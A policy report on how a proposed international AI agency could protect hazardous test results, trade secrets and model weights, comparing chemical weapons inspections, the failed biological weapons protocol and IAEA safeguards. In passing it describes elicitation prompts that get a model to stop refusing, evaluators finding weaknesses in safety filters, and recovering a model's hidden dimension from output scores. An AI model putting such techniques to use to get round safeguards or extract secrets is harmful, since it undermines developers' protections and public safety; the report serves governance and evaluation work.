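# Handling hazardous and proprietary information inside an international AI agency

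## What an international AI agency would have to keep secret

An international AI agency is a proposed body that states would set up to test or inspect advanced AI across borders. None exists. Current testing is national. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models (the most capable at a given time) under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, wrote in a July 2026 opinion piece that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

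Calls for an international AI agency increased in autumn 2026. In September, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, proposed an institution that could set standards and help with verification, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

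Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites since 1957 to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) similarly sends inspectors to member states to verify compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil (2024) observed in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vary but generally involve a body that would set and monitor safety standards for AI and spread its benefits globally.

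An international AI agency would receive some of its secrets from companies and create the rest itself through testing. Comparing it to a nuclear inspectorate overlooks this, because nuclear inspectors mostly measure material that a state already has. An evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests a model, tries to find the most harmful things the model can do, and a successful test leaves some of that harmful output in the logs. An agency that tested for cyberattack skills would therefore end up with working cyberattacks.

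### Four kinds of secret

Dangerous-capability findings are test results showing that a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Suppose evaluators find that a model can take over a common brand of industrial controller without human help. Their file would contain a description of the flaw in the controller, a transcript of the attack and the name of the model that carried it out. Disclosure would hurt the factories and utilities that use the controller, and the people who depend on them. Criminals and hostile intelligence services would want the file, but the manufacturer and every government with the controller in its power grid would also want it, for legitimate reasons. Even a summary has some value to an attacker. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a paper on what the British and American AI safety institutes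 should tell their counterparts abroad, warned that leaked results can steer malicious actors towards research they would not have thought promising. An estimate of how well a model serves one specific misuse could also give someone a reason to break into it.

An agency would also have to keep its tests secret, including the questions, the answer keys and the methods of drawing out a capability that a model does not show when asked plainly (evaluators call this elicitation). An example would be a few hundred expert questions about growing viruses, with correct answers, plus the sequence of prompts that got a model to stop refusing to answer them. The agency would have to keep this material from developers too. If the questions reached a company's training data, deliberately or through carelessness, its next model's score would partly measure memory and be less reliable for everyone who used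 it. Malicious users would also want the material, because they could learn about weapons from an answer key on the subject. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds the by-products of testing to the list, such as the data that evaluators used to retrain a model or the weaknesses they found in its safety filters.

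Trade secrets are commercially valuable information that a company keeps to itself, such as a model's architecture or the way its engineers select and clean training data. Rival companies want them, and so do governments trying to catch up. If they leak, the company bears most of the loss, and its home state may lose part of a technological lead. The agency would suffer too because, as Thurnherr notes, companies that nobody can legally compel to share information may stop doing so.

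Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally leak know-how from one to another. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on outside audits of AI companies, describes a partial remedy called "clean teams", which are staff who see confidential information but are insulated from their own organisation's competitive decisions. Clean teams do not prevent auditors from taking what they remember to a new job.

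Finally, an agency might hold access to the models, or even the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Every party that might want the agency's other secrets would want the weights more, since anyone who copies them has the model. If that happened, the developer would lose exclusive control of its product, and the public would lose whatever protection the developer's safeguards and monitoring gave.

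Information about how to steal weights deserves nearly the same care. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies among the most sensitive things an institute could share, because they could reveal weaknesses that a thief would use. Yet about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October 2026 for an international registry of significant security incidents that should eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible if publication waits until companies have fixed the weaknesses, though somebody would have to judge when they have done so.

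### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives the most widely used account of why true information can be dangerous. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts such hazards in two ways.

One way to sort information hazards is by what is communicated. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can work out alone. Just demonstrating that a nuclear bomb was possible, for example, helped anyone who wanted to build one. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because an adversary has a huge number of ways to do harm and other people's concern shows him which are worth pursuing. An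 AI agency would face all three. If it deleted every technical detail from a report and published only the sentence "this model can attack industrial controllers", it would remove the data hazard but not the idea and attention hazards.

Bostrom also classifies information hazards by their effect, and one subtype is the "intellectual property hazard," the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's know-how and weakens its position. An agency would still have good reason to treat trade secrets separately from other information hazards, because the harm falls on different people. If a company's training recipe leaks, the company suffers, and whether to publish the recipe is usually its own decision. A finding about cyberattacks endangers third parties, so the company's wishes alone cannot determine whether publishing it is safe or withholding it is right.

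In the industrial controller case, the developer may want the finding kept secret because frightening headlines could drive away customers. Bostrom calls this risk an embarrassment hazard and notes that the damage to a large firm can run to billions of dollars. Utilities and the public need a warning. Other governments may need considerably more, because a warning alone doesn't give defenders enough detail to patch the flaw, and the detail they need is close to what an attacker needs to exploit it. Keeping the whole file confidential would serve the developer's commercial interest and fail everyone else, but publishing all of it would be worse.

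Some material is both a trade secret and a hazard. For example, the thresholds at which a company's safety filter blocks a request are commercial know-how, and they would also help someone evade the filter.

Bostrom was wary of secrecy. He wrote that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. Policies that restrict information have historically often served special interests, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on them. Sometimes partial information is dangerous, and releasing more of it reduces the danger. He also declined to estimate how common or serious the hazards are, so his typology can help an agency identify the hazards in the information it holds, but it can't settle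 whether to publish.

### Forms of model access

How much an agency could leak depends heavily on how its evaluators access a model. The shallowest access is through the public interface, where evaluators use the released product as any customer does, so it exposes no company information that a customer could not get. It also produces poor evidence. Charnock and colleagues explain that the product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model is able to do, that query limits may leave too few samples for sound statistics, and that any danger comes to light only after release. Less obviously, the evaluators' questions are also exposed, because they pass through the company's servers, where the company could in principle read them.

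A company can instead give evaluators an interface with the safeguards switched off. It either disables the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, or offers a "helpful-only" version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. Evaluators may also see the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues still call this black-box access because evaluators see only what goes in and what comes out. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes most outside evaluations as using some form of black-box access. The company's engineering secrets stay fairly safe, but the login itself becomes dangerous, because a malicious evaluator or anyone who stole an evaluator's password could ask the unrestricted model for help with a cyberattack.

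Evaluators can gather much more evidence if they can inspect a model's internals as well as question it. With what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, they see some of the model's inner signals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and can retrain it on their own data. White-box access also lets them see and change all of its internal activity. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions and read the answers would need roughly 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, but one who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly.

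A language model's output scores also reveal trade secrets. In the standard design, the last step of the model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers by a fixed matrix to produce one score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries while *d* is only a few thousand, so every list of scores the model can produce lies in a space of *d* dimensions. Someone who collects more than *d* of these lists can find *d*, a basic fact about the model's size, by counting the independent directions among them. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others on attacks of this type, and they warn that white-box access might in some cases allow an evaluator to recover parts of the weights.

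The last form is a copy of the weights. With its own copy, an agency could test in private for as long as it liked and be sure that nobody swapped the model partway through. However, it could not undo a leak. A company can cancel a login, but a stolen copy keeps working, and whoever has it can train the model to stop refusing requests. Most testing probably does not need a copy. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes full white-box access from a "de facto" version, in which evaluators run whatever processes they like on the model without copying its parameters. They might do this through a controlled interface, at the company's premises, or perhaps in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator.

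The depth of access a leak gives is a poor measure of its danger. Word probabilities from a model with all its safeguards in place could help a competitor a good deal and a terrorist hardly at all. A login to the helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, could help a terrorist a good deal and a competitor much less.

### Verification, disclosure and secrecy

An international AI agency would have to learn enough about a model to reach a credible conclusion, disclose enough for others to believe it, and keep everything else secret. Each task is manageable alone, but doing all three is difficult when the same staff must do them with the same files.

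The need to learn enough about a model is a reason to give an agency deep access and plenty of time. Charnock and colleagues worry mainly about false negatives, in which a test misses a dangerous capability, and they argue that shallow access and short deadlines make these more likely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, had about a week. A capability missed by a company's contractor is a problem for that company, whereas if an international agency missed it, governments with no means of checking for themselves would rely on its mistake.

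Disclosure is difficult because the disclosures that are easiest to make prove the least. OpenAI once attested to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement revealed almost nothing, and its worth depends entirely on how far one trusts OpenAI. A government that suspected the agency of favouring the developer's home state would also ask for the transcripts, the methods, some of the questions and the number of attempts, nearly all of which are secrets of the kinds described above.

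An agency that owed equal information to all its members would have to share confidential findings with many governments, and each additional recipient would raise the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 1% chance of leaking a finding, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with ten recipients, and about 86% with all 193 members of the United Nations. The real probabilities are unknown and surely differ from state to state.

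Charnock and colleagues are fairly optimistic that companies can contain the security risks of deeper access with tools that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, expiring accounts, access logs, and on-site reading rooms. This seems right for a company that lets in an evaluator under contract, but it applies less well to an international body. The body's officials may come from states that compete with the developer's own, and they usually have some immunity from national courts, which could prevent the developer from suing over a broken non-disclosure agreement.

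Proposals for openness tend to exempt sensitive information, and the hardest decision is what counts as sensitive. Under a declaration that several governments and AI companies backed in Paris in November 2026, non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The US and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, so the states that host most frontier development have not promised to contribute. For the signatories, how much is published depends on who decides what is sensitive. The developer has a commercial reason to apply the label broadly, its government may have a strategic one, and outsiders cannot check whether the label is justified without seeing the results.

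## Chemical weapons inspections and the biological protocol that failed

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state that supplies information usually decides how sensitive it is. The Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires member states to declare certain chemical plants and admit OPCW inspectors to them. Many of these plants are commercial and make ingredients for products such as inks or pesticides. Inspectors have to examine a company's technology closely enough to rule out weapons production, without taking away its secrets. This makes the OPCW a closer precedent for an AI agency than a body that inspects only government sites.

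The OPCW's confidentiality rules come from two texts. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, lays down the principles. The OPCW's policy on confidentiality (OPCW, 2017), which its member states first adopted in 1997 and have since amended, sets out the working detail.

### Asking only for what is needed

An agency can protect a secret most easily by not collecting it. The annex requires the OPCW to ask for the minimum information it needs and to inspect in the least intrusive way that still does the job on time. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident if it has no bearing on compliance. The policy defines information very broadly, so this ban covers more than notes and photographs. Even an inspector's clothes count as a possible source, presumably because a laboratory could analyse the dust on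 them.

A state must give inspectors the information they need to judge compliance with the Convention, such as how many tonnes of a listed chemical a plant made last year. It may withhold secrets unrelated to the Convention, but it can choose to reveal one to clear up a suspicion. For example, if inspectors wonder why a plant buys more of an ingredient than its output seems to require, the company could show them a wasteful purification step that explains the difference. The inspectors would then have to protect what they had learned.

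A state can take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect its secrets, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. The policy forbids it to use a confidentiality label to hide a violation. If the inspectors still maintain after full consultation that a fact bears on compliance, the state cannot keep it out of their preliminary findings. The state still controls how closely everyone must guard that fact.

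This approach works well when inspectors can say in advance what they are looking for, as OPCW inspectors can with their lists of chemicals and threshold quantities. An AI agency could do the same if its question were narrow, such as whether a company had run a required test before releasing a model. It would have much more difficulty searching for dangerous capabilities that nobody had predicted, because its evaluators could not tell beforehand which of the model's abilities were irrelevant.

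### Three levels of sensitivity

The OPCW classifies confidential information at one of three levels, depending on how much damage an unauthorised disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone.

| Level | Damage from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to the Convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, company or individual | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters between states and the OPCW; internal working papers |
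| Protected | Substantial damage to the same interests | Unpublished information about production processes; inspection reports; plans for coming inspections |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage to the same interests, including national security and commercial secrecy | Samples and the results of analysing them; process diagrams; a list of customers with the quantities each bought |

The policy's examples are only a guide. States' yearly declarations about their chemical plants appear at all three levels, because the state that supplies a declaration chooses its level. OPCW staff who write a confidential document set its provisional level, and the Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, can set the final one. If a state sends unmarked material that looks confidential, the Director-General sets a provisional level and consults the state. Inspectors at a plant treat unmarked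 sensitive information as Highly Protected.

A document that draws on several sources is classified at least as high as the most sensitive one, and higher if the combination reveals more. An AI agency would need the same rule. Test results for one model might be fairly harmless, but a table comparing how easily testers got past each company's safeguards would show criminals which model to use.

These rules give states little reason to choose a low classification level. A label lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a limit, and the OPCW cannot lower it without the state's written consent. Inspection reports that rely on the state's information carry the state's label too. Declassified information becomes public only after a separate decision to release it. If an AI agency adopted the same rules, a host state (the state whose law governs a developer) could put the top label on every unwelcome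 finding about its companies and leave it there indefinitely.

The OPCW limits this problem by separating how sensitive an item is from who may see it. An item's classification level determines how people must handle it. Copying a Highly Protected document, for example, normally requires the recorded consent of a senior official other than the person making the copy. Access depends on need to know, the rule that people see only the secret information their task requires, so rank alone doesn't entitle staff to see a document. Member states are always considered to need the data that assure them of other states' compliance, and the OPCW sends them that data whatever its level. Otherwise, a state could hide its declaration from its rivals by marking it Highly Protected.

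The Convention's negotiators had considered classifying information by who could read it. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, described a draft with four categories: information for the public, for member states, for the organisation's staff alone, and information that must never leave the plant. The scheme was simpler than the one that states eventually adopted, but it gave staff no way to mark an item as both highly sensitive and open to every member state.

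An AI agency could copy this separation quite easily, but the list of information that every state receives would be harder to copy. Other governments could do little harm with a declaration that a plant made 50 tonnes of an ink ingredient, whereas a statement that a named model can attack industrial controllers could do harm by itself. The agency would probably have to send all its members less information, such as the date of a test and whether the developer had fixed the problems, and give the details only to governments that needed them for defence.

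### An inspection from agreement to report

Suppose a factory in India makes 50 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks and mustard gas. The Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules by risk, and thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2. Plants that make chemicals of this kind must declare themselves at one tonne a year and can be inspected at 10 tonnes. The Indian National Authority's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for the officials who escort OPCW teams, describes how a visit would proceed.

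A facility agreement between the OPCW and the government sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take and analyse samples, and where confidential papers are kept. Lower-risk plants, such as those that make Schedule 3 chemicals, have no facility agreement. Inspections there last at most 24 hours, compared with 96 hours for Schedule 2 plants, and inspectors see records only if they and the escorts agree that this would help.

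The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, names the inspectors and lists their equipment. At the plant, the team receives a briefing of up to three hours on the site's layout, activities and access restrictions. The inspectors then check that the plant's activities match its declaration, that it is not making any Schedule 1 chemicals (the highest-risk category) and that nobody is diverting chemicals to banned uses. They may look at where raw materials arrive, the pipes, the waste area and the outside of the reaction vessels. Seeing the outside of a vessel helps them judge how much the plant could make without revealing much about the chemistry inside.

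If no facility agreement exists yet and the team asks to see another part of the site, the escorts use managed access, an inspection under negotiated limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. They might cover a piece of equipment or route the inspectors around a research laboratory. The inspectors accept a partial view in exchange for access. If the limits leave a doubt, the inspectors record it in their report and the OPCW takes it up with the government later, so a company that hides too much prolongs the inquiry into its site.

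Process diagrams, site plans and customer lists can stay locked up at the plant, where the inspectors read them during the visit. The team treats them as Highly Protected, but they never reach the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, so nobody can steal them from there. AI companies could likewise let inspectors read about their training methods only on the premises. However, officials at headquarters cannot recheck papers kept on site, and the next team has to trust that the company has not altered them. An AI agency could detect alterations by keeping a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

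Samples are harder to limit because they contain far more information than inspectors need. Inspectors want to know whether the plant makes what it declared and whether any Schedule 1 chemical is present. A full analysis could also identify impurities, which may reveal how the company makes its product. Under the principle of minimum information, analysts should look only for chemicals relevant to the Convention. When samples go to outside laboratories, OPCW policy requires procedures that address the risk of analysts learning more than that. The laboratories must sign secrecy agreements, and the inspected state is told when they have destroyed or returned the samples.

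The precautions also cover information that inspectors might carry out by accident. Inspectors may have to change clothes, leave personal belongings outside an area or clean their instruments. If an instrument may have picked up a secret, they can send it to headquarters under a joint seal for decontamination, and the inspected state can have a representative watch. As a last resort, they leave the instrument behind. The state also receives copies of the material the team collects, and information it regards as confidential may leave the site only if the state consents or has a copy.

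An AI agency could not adopt this copying rule unchanged, because giving the developer a complete copy of the evaluator's files would reveal test questions that have to stay secret. Chemical inspectors have less of this problem, since a factory that knows they will look for nerve agents can't easily use that knowledge to change what is in its pipes. A compromise would be to give the developer a list of the type and size of every file that leaves, and to let a neutral person check the contents.

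After the inspection, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the escorts and the plant's staff. They complete the preliminary report within 24 hours, and an escort countersigns it. A final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance, follows within 10 days, and the government can comment on it. Other member states do not automatically receive the final report. They get the declarations, general reports on verification and whatever else the Convention entitles them to. If necessary, the OPCW must put an inspection report into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone besides the inspected state. The public gets only general information, unless a state agrees to the release of information about itself.

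Guidance from the OPCW (2008) made document delivery deliberately slow. A member state's representative made an appointment, showed an identity card and handed over or collected the document in front of two staff members. The fax announcing that a document was ready for collection omitted its title if the title was confidential. The guidance asked states not to use e-mail, post or couriers, because the OPCW could not guarantee that nobody had read the contents on the way. The 2017 policy provides for secure electronic transmission. Hand delivery might suit an AI agency's most sensitive reports, but a warning about a flaw that attackers could exploit within days would need a faster method.

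### Staff, breaches and immunity

Every OPCW job description specifies what confidential information the employee needs. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it, although the annex also bans disclosure after employment without any time limit. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about it. Staff must log each time anyone opens a confidential item. They store information, as far as they can, in a form that does not directly identify the plant it describes.

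The 30-day rule lets a state raise concerns, for example that an employee used to work for a competitor of the inspected company. For an AI agency, a month would be a long wait if an expert had to examine a dangerous model quickly. A government would also learn from the notice exactly who was about to know its secrets, which would help an intelligence service that wanted to put pressure on that person. An agency could reduce the delay by clearing a pool of experts in advance, but governments would still learn who the experts were.

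The OPCW has suffered leaks by insiders and attempts at hacking. Its rules define a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the intention or consequences. Staff also violate the rules if they handle information so carelessly that they create a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing gets out. The Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient sign of a violation or whenever a state alleges a breach, and can suspend an employee or withdraw access during the investigation. The final report comes in a full version for those directly involved and a version without secrets for any other state that asks, since an account of a leak could otherwise spread the leaked material further.

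The punishments are modest compared with the value of some trade secrets. Serving staff face ordinary OPCW disciplinary measures. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on future OPCW employment, or the loss of benefits such as provident fund money. Prosecution is difficult because staff have immunity from national courts for their official work, and they can keep it after they leave. The Director-General may waive it only for a serious breach, after the investigation has established who was responsible and that damage resulted. Even then, prosecution requires a country whose courts have jurisdiction. If the culprit lives in a state outside the Convention, the Director-General can do little more than seek permission to encourage that state to act.

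A company whose secrets leaked would have little recourse of its own. Under the OPCW annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, and the policy leaves compensation to states. The procedures give companies no right to demand an investigation, so a company would normally ask its government to allege a breach.

If a dispute over a breach involves both a state and the OPCW, it goes to the Confidentiality Commission. States nominate the Commission's 20 members, four from each of the Convention's five regions, but members serve in a personal capacity and cannot hold any other OPCW office. Two states can also take a dispute with each other to the Commission. It tries mediation first and, if that fails, writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision if two states agree to arbitration, but the rules provide no equivalent for a dispute between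 a state and the OPCW.

This system seems designed mainly to reassure states and correct mistakes. It would do little to deter an employee whom a competitor had offered a fortune. An AI agency's secrets could be worth far more than a chemical process, particularly if it held model weights, and the threat of losing a pension would not protect them. A stronger agency could require staff to agree in advance that a named country's courts may try them for theft. States might resist this because immunity also protects inspectors from governments that dislike their findings.

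### Trial inspections and the chemical industry

These rules took shape while companies and governments were trying out inspections. Greco's paper, written in November 1991 while the Convention was still under negotiation, describes a widespread belief that the treaty could pose the highest risk of losing confidential information yet seen in arms control. The main Western chemical industry associations nevertheless supported the treaty in principle, but insisted on protection for their business secrets. Their representatives met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva, and in June 1991 they submitted joint proposals on how to verify that plants were not producing weapons.

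The chemical industry influenced some of the results. It strongly supported facility agreements because they can take account of each site's particular secrets. Greco considered them too costly, and Sweden, which proposed moving away from them, pointed out that without them the organisation would not have to store detailed information about the plants. The eventual regime uses them only for the riskier plants. On other questions companies got less than they wanted. The European chemical industry's federation proposed that additional spot inspections should check only for Schedule 1 chemicals, to limit the loss of secrets. Most Western governments thought this would make the checks ineffective, and the OPCW now inspects plants that handle chemicals on any of the three schedules, as well as many other plants.

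Governments also held national trial inspections to rehearse the procedures at their own sites. Britain ran four at military facilities and tested random selective access, in which inspectors see a sample of a site instead of all of it. It concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning secrets that did not concern them, even where it stored nuclear weapons. Other countries' trials identified instruments that could check ammunition depots without revealing sensitive information. The United States tried an East German idea of inspecting in stages, each more intrusive than the one before. According to several trial reports, confidentiality disputes were much easier to resolve when inspectors and site staff cooperated.

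In these trials, governments were inspecting their own sites, so nobody was trying to hide a weapon and no inspector was secretly working for a rival. The trials could show that a procedure was workable, but they were poor evidence that it would catch a cheat or stop a spy. They still helped by turning the general claim that inspection would expose everything into specific problems that negotiators could address. National AI safety institutes could run similar rehearsals on older models before any treaty existed, and they would learn more if some participants had instructions to cheat or steal.

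Greco also noticed that the draft annex made no reference to proposals from the companies that owned the plants, and he suggested requiring governments to take them into account. The final annex still gives only the state the right to propose protective measures. That is workable when a government understands its chemical industry reasonably well. With frontier AI, the developer may be the only party that knows which details are valuable, so a government speaking on its behalf could protect the wrong ones.

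### The protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In the 1990s its member states began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, facility visits, investigations and an organisation to run them. In *Article IV*, Pearson and Sims (2000) compared the confidentiality clauses in the draft of early 2000 with the chemical weapons rules and found them broadly similar, though the biological draft was stricter in several places.

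| Subject | Chemical rules | Draft biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Staff secrecy agreements | Last for employment plus five years | Have no time limit |
| Clearing an employee to see a state's information | The state receives 30 days' notice | The state receives 30 days' notice and can refuse |
| Giving information to outside experts | The OPCW notifies the state | The state must explicitly consent |
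| Releasing information about a state | That state must consent | That state and the state that supplied the information must both consent |
| Staff articles, talks and broadcasts about the organisation | General rules on releasing information apply | The Director-General must approve each one |

Other clauses would have required the organisation to keep records for ten years of who opened confidential items, and to avoid, as far as possible, any access to information unrelated to the protocol. The draft also included a Confidentiality Commission, which a state could call on if 60 days of consultation did not settle a complaint. The negotiators were avoiding the word "verification".

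Pearson and Sims thought the organisation could still work effectively under the draft's opening paragraph on confidentiality, which includes the rule about unrelated information, but they wanted to loosen several later clauses. The organisation would be small, so it would rely on outside experts to help investigate suspected violations. If the state under investigation had to consent before an expert saw confidential information, it could keep experts away when the organisation most needed them. The draft also forbade the organisation to handle any confidential information until member states had approved its detailed rules, so a long argument over those rules could have stopped it from starting work. Pearson and Sims warned that the limits on public statements would make the organisation look secretive, and that few people would then recognise its benefits.

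In 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, citing the risk to confidential business information among its reasons. Companies in the industry raised similar objections. The concern is serious in biology because a company's most valuable secret may be a living organism, such as a microbe bred over years to produce a drug unusually well. A few cells on a swab or sleeve could be enough for a competitor to grow its own supply. A trace of chemical on an inspector's clothes might reveal what a factory makes, but a competitor could not grow more from it.

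Supporters of the protocol could point to the chemical precedent. Chemical companies also had valuable secrets, and by 2001 they had accepted four years of inspections under rules that were in some respects looser than those in the biological draft. Inspectors could have left samples at the site, changed clothes and worked under managed access. The strength of this argument depends on whether inspectors could learn enough while staying away from the microbes. Chemical inspectors can rely heavily on quantities, because making a militarily useful stock of mustard gas takes tonnes of ingredients. Quantities are less useful to biological inspectors, because a weapons maker can grow a large amount from a tiny culture when needed. Biological inspectors may therefore have to examine the organisms themselves, which are what the company wants to hide. In early 2000 the negotiators had still not settled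 this question. The heading of the draft's section on access during investigations was in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text, and the word "managed" was bracketed separately.

The United States had other reasons for its decision, so better protection for companies might not have saved the protocol. Still, the draft shows that stricter confidentiality clauses are not enough to win a sceptical government's consent. Most of the additional restrictions governed what staff could do with information once they had it. They did much less for companies worried about what an inspector might touch or carry away.

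Frontier AI resembles the biological case more than the chemical one in this respect. Like a production strain, model weights are compact, and a thief with one copy can make as many more as he wants. The evidence that evaluators need also comes from the model itself, so they can't stay away from it the way a chemical inspector can stay outside a reaction vessel. But they can question or even modify a model that remains on the developer's computers, and there is no close equivalent for a swab. A developer that feared theft would probably find that arrangement more reassuring than lifetime secrecy agreements with all the agency's staff.

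## Nuclear safeguards: how the IAEA protects industrial secrets and weapon designs

IAEA inspectors have decades of experience, much of it at commercial plants, whereas the biological protocol's secrecy clauses were never tested in an inspection. The inspectors come across trade secrets, as chemical inspectors do, and also knowledge that could help a government build a nuclear weapon. Some information is both, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge, which is valuable to a rival company and more valuable to a state that wants a bomb.

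### How the duty of secrecy grew

The IAEA's duty to protect secrets began as a rule for individuals. Article VII.F of its founding treaty, the Statute, which took effect in 1957, forbids the Director General and staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their work. The text, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), counts guards as staff and forbids member states to try to influence any of them.

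The Statute requires the IAEA to protect confidential information, but Article VIII also requires it to collect the scientific information that members supply, make it accessible and encourage members to exchange more. An AI agency that both inspected companies and spread the benefits of AI would have the same duties to protect and share information, and its staff would need a rule for deciding which duty applies to a particular file.

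The first detailed rules came in 1965 with INFCIRC/66, which covers individual plants and consignments of material. NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) gives the text of this and the later agreements. Under paragraph 13 of INFCIRC/66, staff who learn a secret may pass it only to the Director General and to colleagues he has authorised to have it for their work. Paragraph 14 bars the IAEA itself from giving what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with a few exceptions. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the IAEA, may receive specific information as far as the work requires. The Board may also decide to publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards. Publishing anything more needs the agreement of every state directly concerned.

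In 1972 the IAEA issued INFCIRC/153, the standard agreement for states that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons. It covers all the nuclear material a country uses for peaceful purposes, whereas earlier safeguards covered single plants. Paragraph 5 repeats most of the earlier ban but tightens it by requiring the Board to get the consent of the states concerned even to publish a summary.

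INFCIRC/153 also limits what leaves the country. Inspectors need to know a plant's layout to decide where to put cameras and seals, but a state may regard some drawings as particularly sensitive. Under paragraph 8, it can ask the IAEA to examine those drawings on the state's premises, as long as they remain available there for further examination. OPCW inspectors read process diagrams at chemical plants in much the same way.

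A company that wants this kind of protection has to go through its government. In the United States, it applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), identifying the document and giving its full reasons. The NRC's policy is to weigh the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. This process guarantees a company more than the chemical rules do, since the company can at least argue its case in writing to someone who knows the industry. Under a regulation reproduced on FindLaw, plants must admit an IAEA representative once the NRC's safeguards office has confirmed in writing who the person is and that the visit is authorised.

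The IAEA's routine findings under this agreement are designed to reveal little. For each part of a plant, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. Suppose a plant's books show 500 kg of plutonium and the inspectors measure 499.2 kg, with a possible error of plus or minus 1.5 kg. The missing 0.8 kg is within the error and far below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. This tells a reader that the accounts balance without revealing how the plant works. No comparable number exists for a frontier model. A score on a test of cyberattack skills means little unless the reader also knows how hard the questions were and how persistently the evaluators tried to draw out the model's skills.

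The newest text is the Additional Protocol of 1997. Governments wanted the IAEA to be able to look beyond declared sites because Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. A state that accepts the protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its plans for the next ten years and even research that involves no nuclear material. In return, Article 15 obliges the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, with rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. At the end of 2025, the protocol was in force in 144 states and for Euratom, the European nuclear authority.

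### Inside the Secretariat

The Board approved the confidentiality regime in 1997. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists the regime's main elements as classification, need-to-know access and several layers of security controls. The Department of Safeguards, which runs inspections, writes and administers its own security policies instead of relying on the wider organisation's. It keeps the more highly classified information on a network not connected to the internet.

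The IAEA shares almost nothing it receives from a state with other governments, whereas the OPCW sends member states one another's declarations. Most governments therefore have to rely on the IAEA staff's conclusions. This removes much of the risk that comes from having nearly 200 recipients, but it makes confidentiality depend more on the security of one building in Vienna.

The IAEA has modernised some of its information handling faster than its legal texts suggest. By June 2025, 127 states were sending reports and declarations through a secure web portal that logs each exchange. The IAEA's safeguards department has also introduced a chatbot whose language model runs offline on the agency's premises, so staff can use it without sending safeguards data to an outside company.

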